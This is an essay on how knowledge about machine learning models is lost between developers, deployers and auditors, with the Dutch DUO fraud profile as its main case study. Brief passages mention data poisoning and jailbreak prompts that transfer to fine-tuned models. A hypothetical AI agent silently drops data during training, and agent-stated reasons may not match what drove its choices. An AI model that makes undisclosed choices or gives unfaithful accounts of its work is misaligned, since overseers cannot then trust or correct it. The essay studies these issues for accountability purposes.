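# The disconnect between the developers and users of machine learning models, and what it means for auditors and regulators

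## What the disconnect is and why it matters for machine learning

A machine learning model is software that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers collect data on past cases, say loan applications and whether each borrower repaid, and run a training procedure that searches for a pattern connecting the two. The model is then used on new cases, often for years and often by people who had no part in making it. These users sometimes need to know things that only the developers knew, such as why the model predicts one outcome and not another, which cases they left out of the data, and where the model did badly in tests. The developer-user disconnect occurs when users can no longer find these things out.

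The term comes from *Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019), which predicted "a growing disconnect" between the engineers who develop models and the users, regulators and auditors who deal with them afterwards. The paper called this inevitable for two reasons. First, models stay in use for years, while the staff who built them move to other projects or employers. Second, organisations pass models to one another through user communities, commercial marketplaces and "model zoos" (public collections of ready-trained models), so the people running a model may never have had contact with the people who made it.

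In their hypothetical example, an organisation in 2025 is still running a model that its makers put on a marketplace in 2019, and an everyday business process may now depend on it. An auditor asks whether the data came from ethical sources and whether the engineers had suitable training. The check is quick if the records are good, but if they are poor, it may be impossible to validate the model, and the organisation then has to pay for a replacement.

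A deployed model can become unacceptable even if it hasn't changed. A regulator might tighten the rules, or someone might show that a data source was biased or that an attacker had planted misleading examples in it. If the problem is a data source, the deployer has to work out whether its own model used that source.

Barclay and colleagues support all this with arguments rather than measurements. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and so are the inputs to their proposed visibility score, which rates how much a user can learn about each contribution to a model. They also concede that losing touch with the developers will generally cause no trouble until there is an inspection, an audit or a legal challenge. That seems right, and it probably explains why organisations let contact lapse.

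A follow-up paper, *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), recast the forecast as a form of technical debt, the programmers' term for a shortcut that saves work now but creates more work later. It noted that similar worries had arisen when governments began to adopt off-the-shelf software. It also reported that third-party providers had developed and implemented 24% of machine learning uses in UK financial services. That figure is old, but it shows that sharing models was already ordinary practice when the forecast was new.

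### The parties, the parts and the audit

"User" could mean the bank that runs a loan model or the customer whose application the model scores. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model. The customer is the affected person, who may never learn that a model was involved. The developer is whoever chose the data, trained the model and tested it. An auditor examines the model, and a regulator is a public body that enforces the rules of some field and can usually compel answers. A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer, but the disconnect can still arise within the bank after the original team leaves.

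Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller observe in *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility* that software developers, in turn, are commonly unaware of all the uses their work may have, and do not control who buys it or what kinds of system it ends up in. A developer who discovers a flaw in a model after release may therefore not know whom to warn.

An audit is a systematic check of a model, and of how an organisation uses it, against a stated standard such as a law, a technical norm or the organisation's own policy. Internal auditors work for the organisation that built or runs the model, though preferably not in the team that did so, and they can ask the developers questions if they are still there. Some external auditors work under contract, with whatever access the contract grants. Others, such as journalists or academics, test a public system uninvited, with little to go on except its outputs.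 A regulatory audit is one that a public authority carries out or orders under legal powers, which may include the power to question staff and to demand documents, though the latter is of limited use if nobody wrote the documents.

An examination of a machine learning model can cover its training data, training code, weights, tests and documents. The training data are the past cases, and the training code is the procedure that learns from them. The weights are the numbers that this procedure settles on, and they determine how the finished model turns an input into an output. The tests are the cases the developer held back for checking, along with the results on them. The documents are what the developer wrote down about purpose, choices and known limits. A deployer commonly receives the weights, enough code to run them and some documents. Even the full set leaves out how people use the model.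 *Like Circles in the Water*, by Sileno, Boer and colleagues, argues that the practices around an algorithm, rather than its program or data, ultimately settle what its decisions mean. For example, a risk score has a different effect if an official treats it as a verdict rather than a hint.

### Why a trained model suffers more than ordinary software

Ordinary software often stays in use after the people who wrote it are gone. If a conventional loan program refuses everyone below a certain income, that rule is written somewhere in its code. A newcomer may not know why that threshold was chosen, but can find it and change it.

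A trained loan model has no line of code that states its lending rule. The training code $T$, run on data $D$ with settings $s$, produces the model's weights $w$, so $w = T(D, s)$. The same $T$ run on another bank's records gives a model that treats applicants differently, so an auditor learns very little about how this model behaves by reading $T$. Reading $w$ helps if the model is a short formula, but hardly at all if it is a neural network with millions of weights. In general, nobody can work backwards from $w$ to $D$ and $s$, because many combinations of data and settings could have led to a model that behaves the same way on the cases at hand.

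Much of what went into $D$ and $s$ was human judgement, and little of it is visible in the finished model. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages of building and running a model. Developers turn an aim into a task that a machine can learn and assemble a dataset. They, or perhaps another team, pick a type of model, often an existing design from another company. Developers then run the training many times with different settings and keep the model that does best on a measure they chose themselves. Another group monitors the model once it is in use. Harm can start at any of these stages, even in the choice of a random seed (the arbitrary number that sets the chance elements of training). In a loan model, for example, the first step involves deciding what counts as "creditworthy". Bank records don't contain creditworthiness, so the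 developers have to substitute something they do contain, such as a missed payment within a year. The finished model embodies that substitution, but an outsider who has only the weights can't see that anyone made it or what the alternatives were.

Errors are also harder to interpret. A fault in a conventional program is a departure from what somebody intended, but everybody expects a trained model to get some answers wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that was 94% accurate in tests. When it misses a cancer, that may be one of the expected six errors in a hundred, or a sign that the model is now being used on patients unlike those in its training data. They worry that developers can use this ambiguity to dodge blame. An auditor has the more basic problem that the 94% means little without knowing whose skin the developers tested the model on.

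Publishing the code is less likely to make up for absent developers with machine learning models than with conventional software. *Opening the sources of accountability*, an article in the journal First Monday, makes a decent case for open-source development of conventional software, but it also distinguishes between two kinds of failure. Careful review of the code can usually catch plain programming mistakes. It is much less useful when the designers' picture of the world left something out, as when an American missile warning system mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. The most important failures in trained models tend to be of this second kind, because a model's only information about the world is its data.

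### Knowledge that stays with the builders

Even for ordinary software, the code and documents have never contained everything its programmers know. In the classic argument for this, *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of something means being able to do it and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why that part is the way it is, and can see how best to change the program when the world changes.

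Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code, full documentation, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B was competent and motivated. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, ignoring facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years the original structure was still visible in it, but "made entirely ineffective by amorphous additions of many different kinds".

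His second example is a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked with it since the design stage and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but they kept running into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

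Naur therefore described programs as living or dead. A program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible" and thought it better to discard the program text and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

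Two anecdotes are weak support for "strictly impossible", and Naur offers no comparison with teams that managed well on documents alone. Barn and Clark object that a theory must be something one can state independently of the program. If they are right, people could write down at least part of what Naur thought inexpressible. But a weaker claim is enough here: willing readers with good documents still missed things that mattered. Naur also qualified his claim by remarking that nobody would hand a wholly dead program to newcomers with no knowledge of the original team's theory, but a model from a marketplace is often handed over in just this way. An auditor, unlike group B, may not want to modify anything, but still needs to ask why a part is there and what it stands for, and Naur thought only a holder of the theory could answer such questions.

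### Many hands

Naur's groups knew whom to contact, but with a machine learning model it is often unclear who that would be. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) defines the problem of many hands, a term from political theory, as the difficulty of assigning responsibility in an organisation where many individuals contribute to its decisions. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the idea to computing in a 1996 essay and revisited it for machine learning in the paper she wrote with Cooper and colleagues.

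Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels. Companies produce software in settings where no single person answers for all the decisions. Within those companies, separate groups write separate modules and build in other people's code. The finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware, so after an accident it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them caused it. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose overdoses killed and injured cancer patients. In a passage reproduced in Pecorino's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*, she names people who should have answered for it, from the operator who denied that a burn was possible to the software engineers, quality assurance staff and executives. She insisted that the number of people involved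 did not make the deaths accidents.

Large companies train general-purpose models, such as the language model BERT, and release them for others to adapt. The adapted model then becomes a component in a product, and many people have a part in building both. Cooper and colleagues point to the gap between the general purpose the original developer had in mind for the model and the specific use the final developer puts it to. If the product discriminates, part of the blame may belong to the original developer for not saying what the model was unfit for, and part to the adapter for not checking.

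They are nonetheless fairly optimistic, and call the tracing of such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". Despite the apparent contradiction, they and Naur are mostly talking about different things. A record can establish who supplied a dataset and who trained a model on it, but Naur doubted that any record could convey why they thought the dataset good enough.

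### Who built it, how they built it, and why it gave this answer

A user can easily have the answer to one of these questions and not another, though people often treat them as a single question of "transparency" or the "black box". A hospital may know which company sold it a model, and have a contract and a contact name, but know nothing about the patients in the training data. An anonymous upload may come with all its data and code, so that anyone with enough computing power could rebuild the model, yet there is nobody to ask about the choices behind it.

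Explainability research tries to solve a separate problem, which is to show why a model gave a particular answer to a particular input. For a simple weighted formula, the kind of model behind reoffending scores such as OxRec, which Dutch probation services adopted, simple arithmetic shows how much each item added to the score. It does not show which people the weights came from, or whether anyone checked the formula on people like the one now being scored. By contrast, the developers of a large neural network may be available to answer questions, with all their records, and still be unable to say why it produced a particular answer.

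The developer-user disconnect is chiefly a loss of knowledge about who built a model and how. Better explanation methods would not restore this knowledge, because they start from the finished model, and most of what the developers knew concerns what happened before the model existed. Barclay and colleagues present knowledge of a model's origins as a complement to explainability. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about accountability, that an interpretable model may help but does not identify the person who should answer for a harm.

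## How an organisation forgets a model it built itself

An organisation can lose touch with a model's developers without passing the model to another organisation. A project team builds the model, hands it to the department that will run it, and disbands. Over the next few years, its members change jobs, taking their undocumented knowledge with them. The department keeps running the model because it still produces output, and other teams start to rely on that output. The law changes, and so does the population the model scores, but the model stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to ask about it. Barclay and colleagues expected this, and their visibility score falls as a model ages.

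Often only one or two people have to leave for an organisation to lose its understanding of a model it built. In software research, a project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave it in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) estimates it for 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The method uses each project's history of changes to identify who knew each file well enough to count as its author, then removes the top authors one at a time until more than half the files have none left. In 65% of the projects, this took at most two people. The measure is rough because it infers who understands a file from who wrote it. When developers were asked about the estimates, only 53% of the valid answers agreed even partly.

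A project can survive losing these people. Avelino and colleagues later studied 1,932 popular projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019). They found that 315 had lost all their truck-factor developers at some point, and that 41% of those survived because other developers took over. This is some evidence against Naur's view that nobody can revive a program from its text and documents, although some of the developers who took over had probably worked with those who left. Neither study covered trained models or projects inside companies.

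### A set of rules from 2010

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, is one of the best-documented cases of an organisation forgetting its own model. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for fraud. The profile used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but most of the record-keeping problems could also occur with a trained model.

Students who lived away from their parents could get up to about 2,000 euros a year more than those who lived at home. In 2009, after press reports that some students were lying about their address, the education ministry and DUO's predecessor started a joint project to catch them. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, traces the profile to workshops and a pilot in the Twente region. Officials chose the criteria by drawing on experience and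 common sense and by searching lists of students for patterns. Local investigators tested the criteria on real addresses, and the officials then refined them. In 2010 DUO set the weights using data on 934 students.

The result was a short formula:

$$\text{risk score} = R_1 \times (R_2 + R_3)$$

$R_1$ depended on the type of education, from 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training to 0.8 for university. $R_2$ came from a table that combined the student's age with the distance to the parents' address. $R_3$ was an adjustment based on ages in different records and how long the student had lived away. Younger students, vocational students and students who lived near their parents generally got higher scores. DUO staff then worked through the list, mostly from the top, and picked students by hand for a home visit.

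Anyone with the formula and its tables could compute a score, but by 2023 DUO could not fully explain why the numbers were what they were. According to PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation for the ministry, only a few staff at the ministry and DUO had ever known the profile's origins and justification. PwC held 52 interviews and went through about 3,500 documents, but two former ministry officials who had worked on the original project declined to take part. DUO could not retrieve some of the underlying analyses because the archiving period had expired, although the government's own auditors, whom PwC cites, found that DUO had not deleted or anonymised any personal data from these checks since 2011.

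The clearest loss is the reasoning behind the weights. Algorithm Audit found no documentation of it and could not fully reproduce the 2010 analysis. It also found no record of how DUO had assembled the set of 934 students. This matters because investigators may already have been paying more attention to some groups than others. If so, those groups would have been overrepresented in the data, received higher weights, and then been checked even more.

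Even the formula was hard to establish. PwC describes a score that adds separate values for age, education and distance, whereas Algorithm Audit describes one that multiplies the rest by the education value and includes the extra adjustment $R_3$. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong or simplified, though both teams had DUO's cooperation and were working at about the same time. DUO also initially gave both teams faulty historical data. Algorithm Audit learned only in February 2024 that its figures for 2014 and 2019 had included records from the years before, and it had to revise a report it had already published.

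According to PwC's interviews, no expert ever formally validated the profile. Its designers checked it informally, through a workshop, a pilot in which investigators visited about 80 addresses, and their own sense of whether it seemed logical. PwC also found no risk analysis behind the profile, but thirteen years later an auditor can't easily tell whether one was never done or its records were lost. Algorithm Audit warns that documents it never saw might contradict its findings.

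### The warning that went missing

At least one important finding was written down. In February 2010, the project's steering group had papers showing that the students selected for home visits were mainly vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A draft handover document of 2 June listed as a risk for public communication that misuse seemed more common among minority groups. The next version, circulated before a meeting on 28 June, omitted those sentences. PwC does not say who removed them or why. The ministry's progress reports to parliament also left out the observation, and the project groups handed over their work that October.

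The people who knew about the pattern in 2010 neither investigated it nor changed the profile, so forgetting did not cause the bias. But their successors had even less reason to look, and the figures they saw were reassuring. In 2014 DUO's checks found misuse in 38.9% of the selected cases, compared with 3.6% in a random sample of grant recipients. Staff told PwC that such comparisons strengthened their belief that the checks worked. DUO's yearly reports to the ministry were mainly about money, and the ministry assumed that all was well if it heard nothing.

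The comparison showed that the whole process found more misuse than random selection would have, but not that each criterion was useful, since staff had also picked students by hand. When Algorithm Audit used the random samples from 2014 and 2017 to test the criteria, it found no consistent link between misuse and either age or type of education. Distance was linked to misuse, but only for some distance bands. The samples were small, at 387 and 293 students, and larger samples might give a different result. DUO had had both samples for years and had used them only to estimate how much misuse there was.

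In 2015 the Netherlands replaced the basic grant with loans for new students in higher education, so the profile increasingly scored only vocational students, although its education weights had been set for a population that included university students. DUO considered changing the profile but decided against it. In 2022 the team that ran the checks discussed whether the profile still matched its own view of the risks, and early in 2023 it proposed a second profile that would use only the distances between the addresses of student, parents and school. Distance was the only criterion for which Algorithm Audit later found some support, so the team may have understood the profile's weak points better than the paperwork suggests.

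Legal and political standards changed too, particularly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of nationality in risk models for childcare benefits. The ministry asked in 2017 whether DUO did anything similar. It concluded that age, education and distance were objective characteristics, so there could be no discrimination. DUO reviewed the profile again in 2018 and saw no reason to change the process. DUO's *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) records that when the government later searched its agencies for risk models that used data on people's origins, DUO left this one out because it contained no such data. In a 2022 memo to the minister, DUO conceded that it might have a blind spot and proposed an outside investigation, but none followed.

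All these checks covered what went into the profile, and none covered which students it selected, although the project team had seen that in February 2010. A handover document that still contained the warning might have led the later reviewers to check the selection too.

Journalists eventually asked, and in June 2023 they reported lawyers' statements that 367 of the 376 students the lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The clients of a few lawyers are not a random sample, but DUO stopped using the profile on 21 June.

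### What the investigators could measure, and what followed

DUO held no data on students' origins, so PwC estimated the effect using the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It found that, in every year it examined, students from neighbourhoods where this share was at least 40% were overrepresented among those whom staff picked by hand. Algorithm Audit had considered this method and rejected it because it thought students were too unlike their neighbours for neighbourhood figures to be a good guide to their origins.

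The national statistics office later supplied figures on the students themselves. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these figures to show that the profile had rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff had picked students with this background for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong. These ratios are for 2014, the last full year before the loan reform, and the same pattern appears in other years.

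The profile caused part of this because low-level vocational education and a short distance to the parents both correlate strongly with a non-European background. The manual step then made it worse, probably in part because staff had instructions to select students registered near their parents, whose scores the profile had already raised for that reason. In 2014 a student registered in the same postcode as a parent, but at a different address, had 3.7 times the average risk score and 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials was to blame, though it did not investigate how the bias arose in the manual step.

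The minister accepted in March 2024 that the process had indirectly discriminated, and apologised. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) reports that about 26,800 students had received home visits and that inspectors had found misuse in roughly a third of these cases. The minister said that some of the standards the process failed were fairly recent, but admitted that the ministry and DUO had not adapted to them because they had no working system of evaluation. Algorithm Audit judged the profile by the norms of 2023 to help DUO design something better, and says that this would be too strict a test for assigning blame.

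The Dutch data protection authority went further in a report of 11 November 2024, finding that DUO had violated the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). Computable reported that the authority held DUO's use of the algorithm to be discriminatory and therefore unlawful, and found no objective justification for the selection criteria. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked. A rule that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful with a good enough reason, so an organisation that no longer has its reasons, or never had any, is badly placed to defend the rule.

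In October 2024, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because it had discriminated in selecting students for checks, and could not use that evidence. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* informed parliament of the ruling. The government then decided to repay everyone DUO had fined or asked to return money after these checks. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, a magazine report, gives the cost as 61 million euros for just over 10,000 students. Some of them had presumably broken the rules, but the state could no longer rely on the evidence.

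### What carries over to machine learning

DUO's profile was in one way easy to audit, because it consisted entirely of a formula and some small tables. An outsider could see at a glance that living near one's parents raised the score. With a neural network, an auditor would have had to run experiments to learn even that.

A trained model could be easier to reconstruct than DUO's numbers, which officials arrived at through an analysis that nobody can now fully repeat. If the developers of a trained model keep the data, code and settings, a successor can run the training again and see where the weights came from. That would not reveal why the developers chose those data or that target.

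The case also shows that somebody needs to be responsible for questioning a model, even when its criteria are public. The three main criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO about bias in them before the press investigation. PwC notes that lawyers in two cases did challenge the grounds for selecting students for home visits, but the judges rejected the argument.

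### Undeclared dependants

DUO knew where its scores went, but a large company may not, because a model's output often ends up in a log or shared table where any team can find it. Sculley and colleagues at Google called the teams that quietly build on such output "undeclared consumers" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Suppose a bank's credit model writes its scores to a shared database, and the marketing department starts using them to decide who gets an offer. When the credit team retrains its model, the scores shift, and the marketing system behaves differently for no reason the marketing department can see.

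Forgetting a model does more harm when other teams use its output without telling its owners. The owners become afraid to change or switch off a model they no longer understand, because they don't know what else would break. An auditor who asks what the model is for will hear only about the uses its owners know of. Sculley and colleagues recommended access controls, so that a team has to ask before it can use the output. Their paper draws on experience, contains no measurements and is more than a decade old, but the problem can arise with any kind of model.

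### How models lose accuracy with age

A model whose weights never change can still get worse as the world it describes changes, which is known as drift. DUO's records can't show how much its profile drifted, because nobody measured its accuracy properly at the outset. The share of selected cases with misuse fell from 38.9% in 2014 to 35.3% in 2019, but the student population also changed over that period, and the figures include choices staff made by hand.

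In a controlled study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on data from later and later dates. Quality declined with age in 91% of cases. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quite suddenly. The 91% includes declines of any size, and some may have been too small to matter. People often misread the figure as meaning that nearly all models soon become useless.

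Whether anyone notices that a model has got worse also depends on what they measure. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury in patients at American veterans' hospitals and followed them for nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but the risks they predicted became too high. This error grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed it. To check the predicted risks too, someone would need to know that staff read the scores as probabilities, which is the kind of knowledge that is lost when the original team leaves.

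### When AI agents write the training code

In the cases so far, somebody once understood all or most of the model. That may no longer be true when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks mostly on their own, write the code that prepares the data and trains the model. An engineer might ask for a model that predicts missed loan payments, check that the test results look good, and approve it. The agent may have dropped every applicant with no recorded income from the data. The engineer didn't make that decision and may not know about it. In Naur's terms, the program has no group A, and its truck factor could be zero from the first day.

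An agent's work can, however, leave a full log of instructions, code and intermediate results, which is more than most human developers leave. A company that keeps these logs could look up when the applicants disappeared and perhaps what reason the agent gave, whereas DUO had to ask people to think back thirteen years. Another agent can also explain old code on request, but it has to infer the reason from the code, and its explanation may sound equally convincing whether or not it matches the original reason. Even a reason in the log may not be what led the agent to its choice.

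There is little direct evidence on how well developers understand AI-written code. The most relevant experiment is probably *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete a short task with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. How people used the assistant mattered a lot, and those who asked it to explain things did better than those who simply had it write the code.

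That is a real gap in understanding, and it appeared within minutes of the participants finishing the work. However, they were learning a library with a chat assistant, not supervising agents that build a whole training pipeline. Experienced engineers might do better, or might look less closely. Auditors would most like to know how much a team can still explain about such a pipeline a year or two after its agents wrote it, but there seems to be no study of that yet.

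## What is lost when a model passes from one organisation to another

DUO lost track of its own model over more than ten years. When a model passes from one organisation to another, much of the same knowledge can be lost at the hand-over, because the people who have it never share it.

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) gives the example of a camera system that detects people at the perimeter of a power station. The system might start as academic research and become a ready-trained model in a free software library. A contractor might then train that model further to suit the station's equipment. If a separate company supplied the pictures and another sells the finished security software, the chain has five links: data supplier, developer, adapter, software vendor and deployer.

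The data supplier delivers pictures with every person marked, along with a licence. It doesn't usually deliver the instructions it gave the annotators, the pictures it discarded, or the cases on which the annotators disagreed. It may not have done the marking itself. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how AI companies outsource such work to low-paid workers abroad, partly because weaker privacy and labour laws lower the legal risk. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers increasingly train models on the output of other models, which nobody can trace back to particular real examples.

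Sometimes the developer wouldn't know what to ask. One student told Widder and Nafus that he was building cancer detection software without knowing what the X-ray machine looked like or how it gathered the information. Widder and Nafus doubt that a better description of the dataset would have solved this, because he would have struggled to interpret it.

The developer then passes on the weights, or only an interface through which customers send inputs and get outputs. It may also supply a manual or a model card, a short document on the model's purpose, training, test results and limits. The developer generally keeps the training data because they are valuable, contain personal information or came with a licence that forbids sharing them. Failed experiments also stay behind, because writing them up takes time and no customer pays for it. Suppose the developer tried the detector on night-time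 footage, got poor results and dropped the idea. The adapter may never hear about this, and so may assume that the model works at night.

A model's weaknesses carry over to its adapted versions. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts attackers have optimised against one language model work better on its adapted versions than prompts optimised against an unrelated model. An organisation that adapts a model can therefore inherit a flaw without being told about it.

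A firm that adapts a model for a vendor fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and gives the vendor the new weights and perhaps a test score. The vendor may not even be sure which model the firm started from. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* has been proposed as a way to check whether an outside firm fine-tuned the model its client specified, and whether later updates still descend from that model. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it was just trained on, and models derived from it should inherit that increase, so comparing the increases across models should show which descends from which. The method could recover a model's ancestry, but not the firm's reasons for choosing those examples.

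Finally, the vendor sells the power station a program with alarms, settings and a manual. The vendor has decided how confident the model must be before it raises an alarm, and the station gets this threshold without the reasoning behind it. Products built on language models can also contain system prompts, which are standing instructions that a company adds to whatever the user types. According to *Position is Power* (2025), every organisation in the chain can add prompts that significantly change the model's behaviour, but each can see only its own.

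Secrecy explains only part of the loss. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, accept that suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. They add that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers interact. If the detector misses people in high-visibility jackets because nobody in the training pictures wore one, the developer may not know about the fault.

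### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. The power station knows its vendor and may know the adapter, but has probably never heard of the company that supplied the pictures. The developer put the model in a free library and probably doesn't know that the power station exists.

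Even organisations that deal directly with each other know only part of what they need to assess a model's risks. The provider of an AI service knows how it built the model but often not how customers use it, and the customers seldom know how it was trained or tested. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody in the chain can make a proper risk assessment. They were therefore sceptical of laws built around risk management, including the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. The Act now obliges some suppliers to pass information to their customers.

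The horizon also affects which records exist. A supplier who doesn't know who will later ask for an explanation can't know what to keep. A researcher who publishes a person detector for other researchers has little reason to record what the people in the pictures were wearing, but the power station's auditor may want to know that five years later.

In some systems the chain varies from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a service that detects a face in a video and passes it to a separate service for identification, which may trigger a third system that records the person's presence and raises an alert. It may be clear only afterwards which companies took part, and only if somebody kept a log.

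*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, describes a mental health chatbot used at work. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply. The employer receives a formal report on what may have been a moment of stress. Publishing the language model's weights would not explain this outcome, because the database and the outside service would remain closed.

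These arguments are based on how such services work, and neither paper measures how much companies actually know about their suppliers. How much a company can find out probably depends a good deal on its bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI services typically come with standard contracts, at least for smaller customers, in which providers disclaim responsibility and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service. A large bank may be able to insist on seeing test results before it buys. Hopkins and colleagues likewise observe that big business customers can influence their suppliers.

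Providers could see a little further if they checked who their customers were, as banks must, or monitored how customers used the service. Cobbe and colleagues expect such measures to reveal only one or two more steps. Tracking data flows between companies might reveal more, but the companies would have to cooperate.

### Engineers who think it is someone else's job

Information also gets lost because the people who could supply it, or ask for it, don't see that as their job. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily accepted that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

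One engineer had built a translation demo from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the software framework, because others had made it, and he expected whoever used his demo to know about bias. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another engineer, who led a team making virtual reality software for defence companies, was much closer to the eventual users, but was glad that programme managers acted as a buffer.

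Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody needs to understand how anyone else's part works. Modularity makes large systems possible, but *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) explains that it also breaks up the knowledge a person would need to feel responsible. This could seriously affect records. An engineer who thinks bias in a translation model is the client's concern will probably not test for it, so there will be no result to pass on.

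Information was also lost between colleagues. A user experience researcher said that engineers often filled in his company's ethics assessments and that doing so was not his role, although he was the one who talked to customers. Some participants knew their customers personally but expected this to end as the business grew, because such contact "doesn't scale".

The researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts and referrals, and all but one of the participants were men. The interviews show how some engineers think about responsibility, but not how common the attitude is or how much information is lost because of it. Still, people who see a question as somebody else's are unlikely to keep careful notes on the answer.

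### How much of the chain outsiders can see

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest recent attempt to find out who supplies whom. The researchers started with 36 developers of large models and ran automated Google searches for their deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, financed or worked with whom from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appear only once or twice. When the researchers checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were fully correct, one was partly wrong, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked.

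The map can reveal links that someone looking only at a developer's direct customers might miss. According to one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's language models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service.

However, about 80% of the relationships, counted month by month, appear in only one document, so a slightly different search would probably have missed many of them. The map leaves out unannounced private deals and includes little from paywalled or non-English sources. Some of its content comes from press releases, which can be exaggerated. Cen and colleagues also warn that it is biased towards the part of the chain closest to the large developers. It is likely to have much less on hospitals, councils and small employers, and an auditor is more likely to start from one of these than from OpenAI.

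The map also shows organisations rather than models. An entry can show that IBM rents models from OpenAI for some clients' applications, but not which version is in which client's product, or what data went into that version. The map can't be used to update the old figure of 24% for third-party machine learning in UK finance, because it records reported deals rather than models in use.

For individual models, the best evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download and adapt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and traced families of models from the original through its adaptations. Models further from the original tended to have shorter model cards, with more template and automatically generated text.

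A short card might be good enough if it pointed to a full one for the original model, but many cards don't name an original. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% declared a base model in the site's standard fields and only 7.1% declared their training datasets there. Some models with no declared base were presumably trained from scratch, and some developers may have described their data elsewhere on the page. Even so, someone trying to trace a randomly chosen model back to its data would usually get stuck at the first step.

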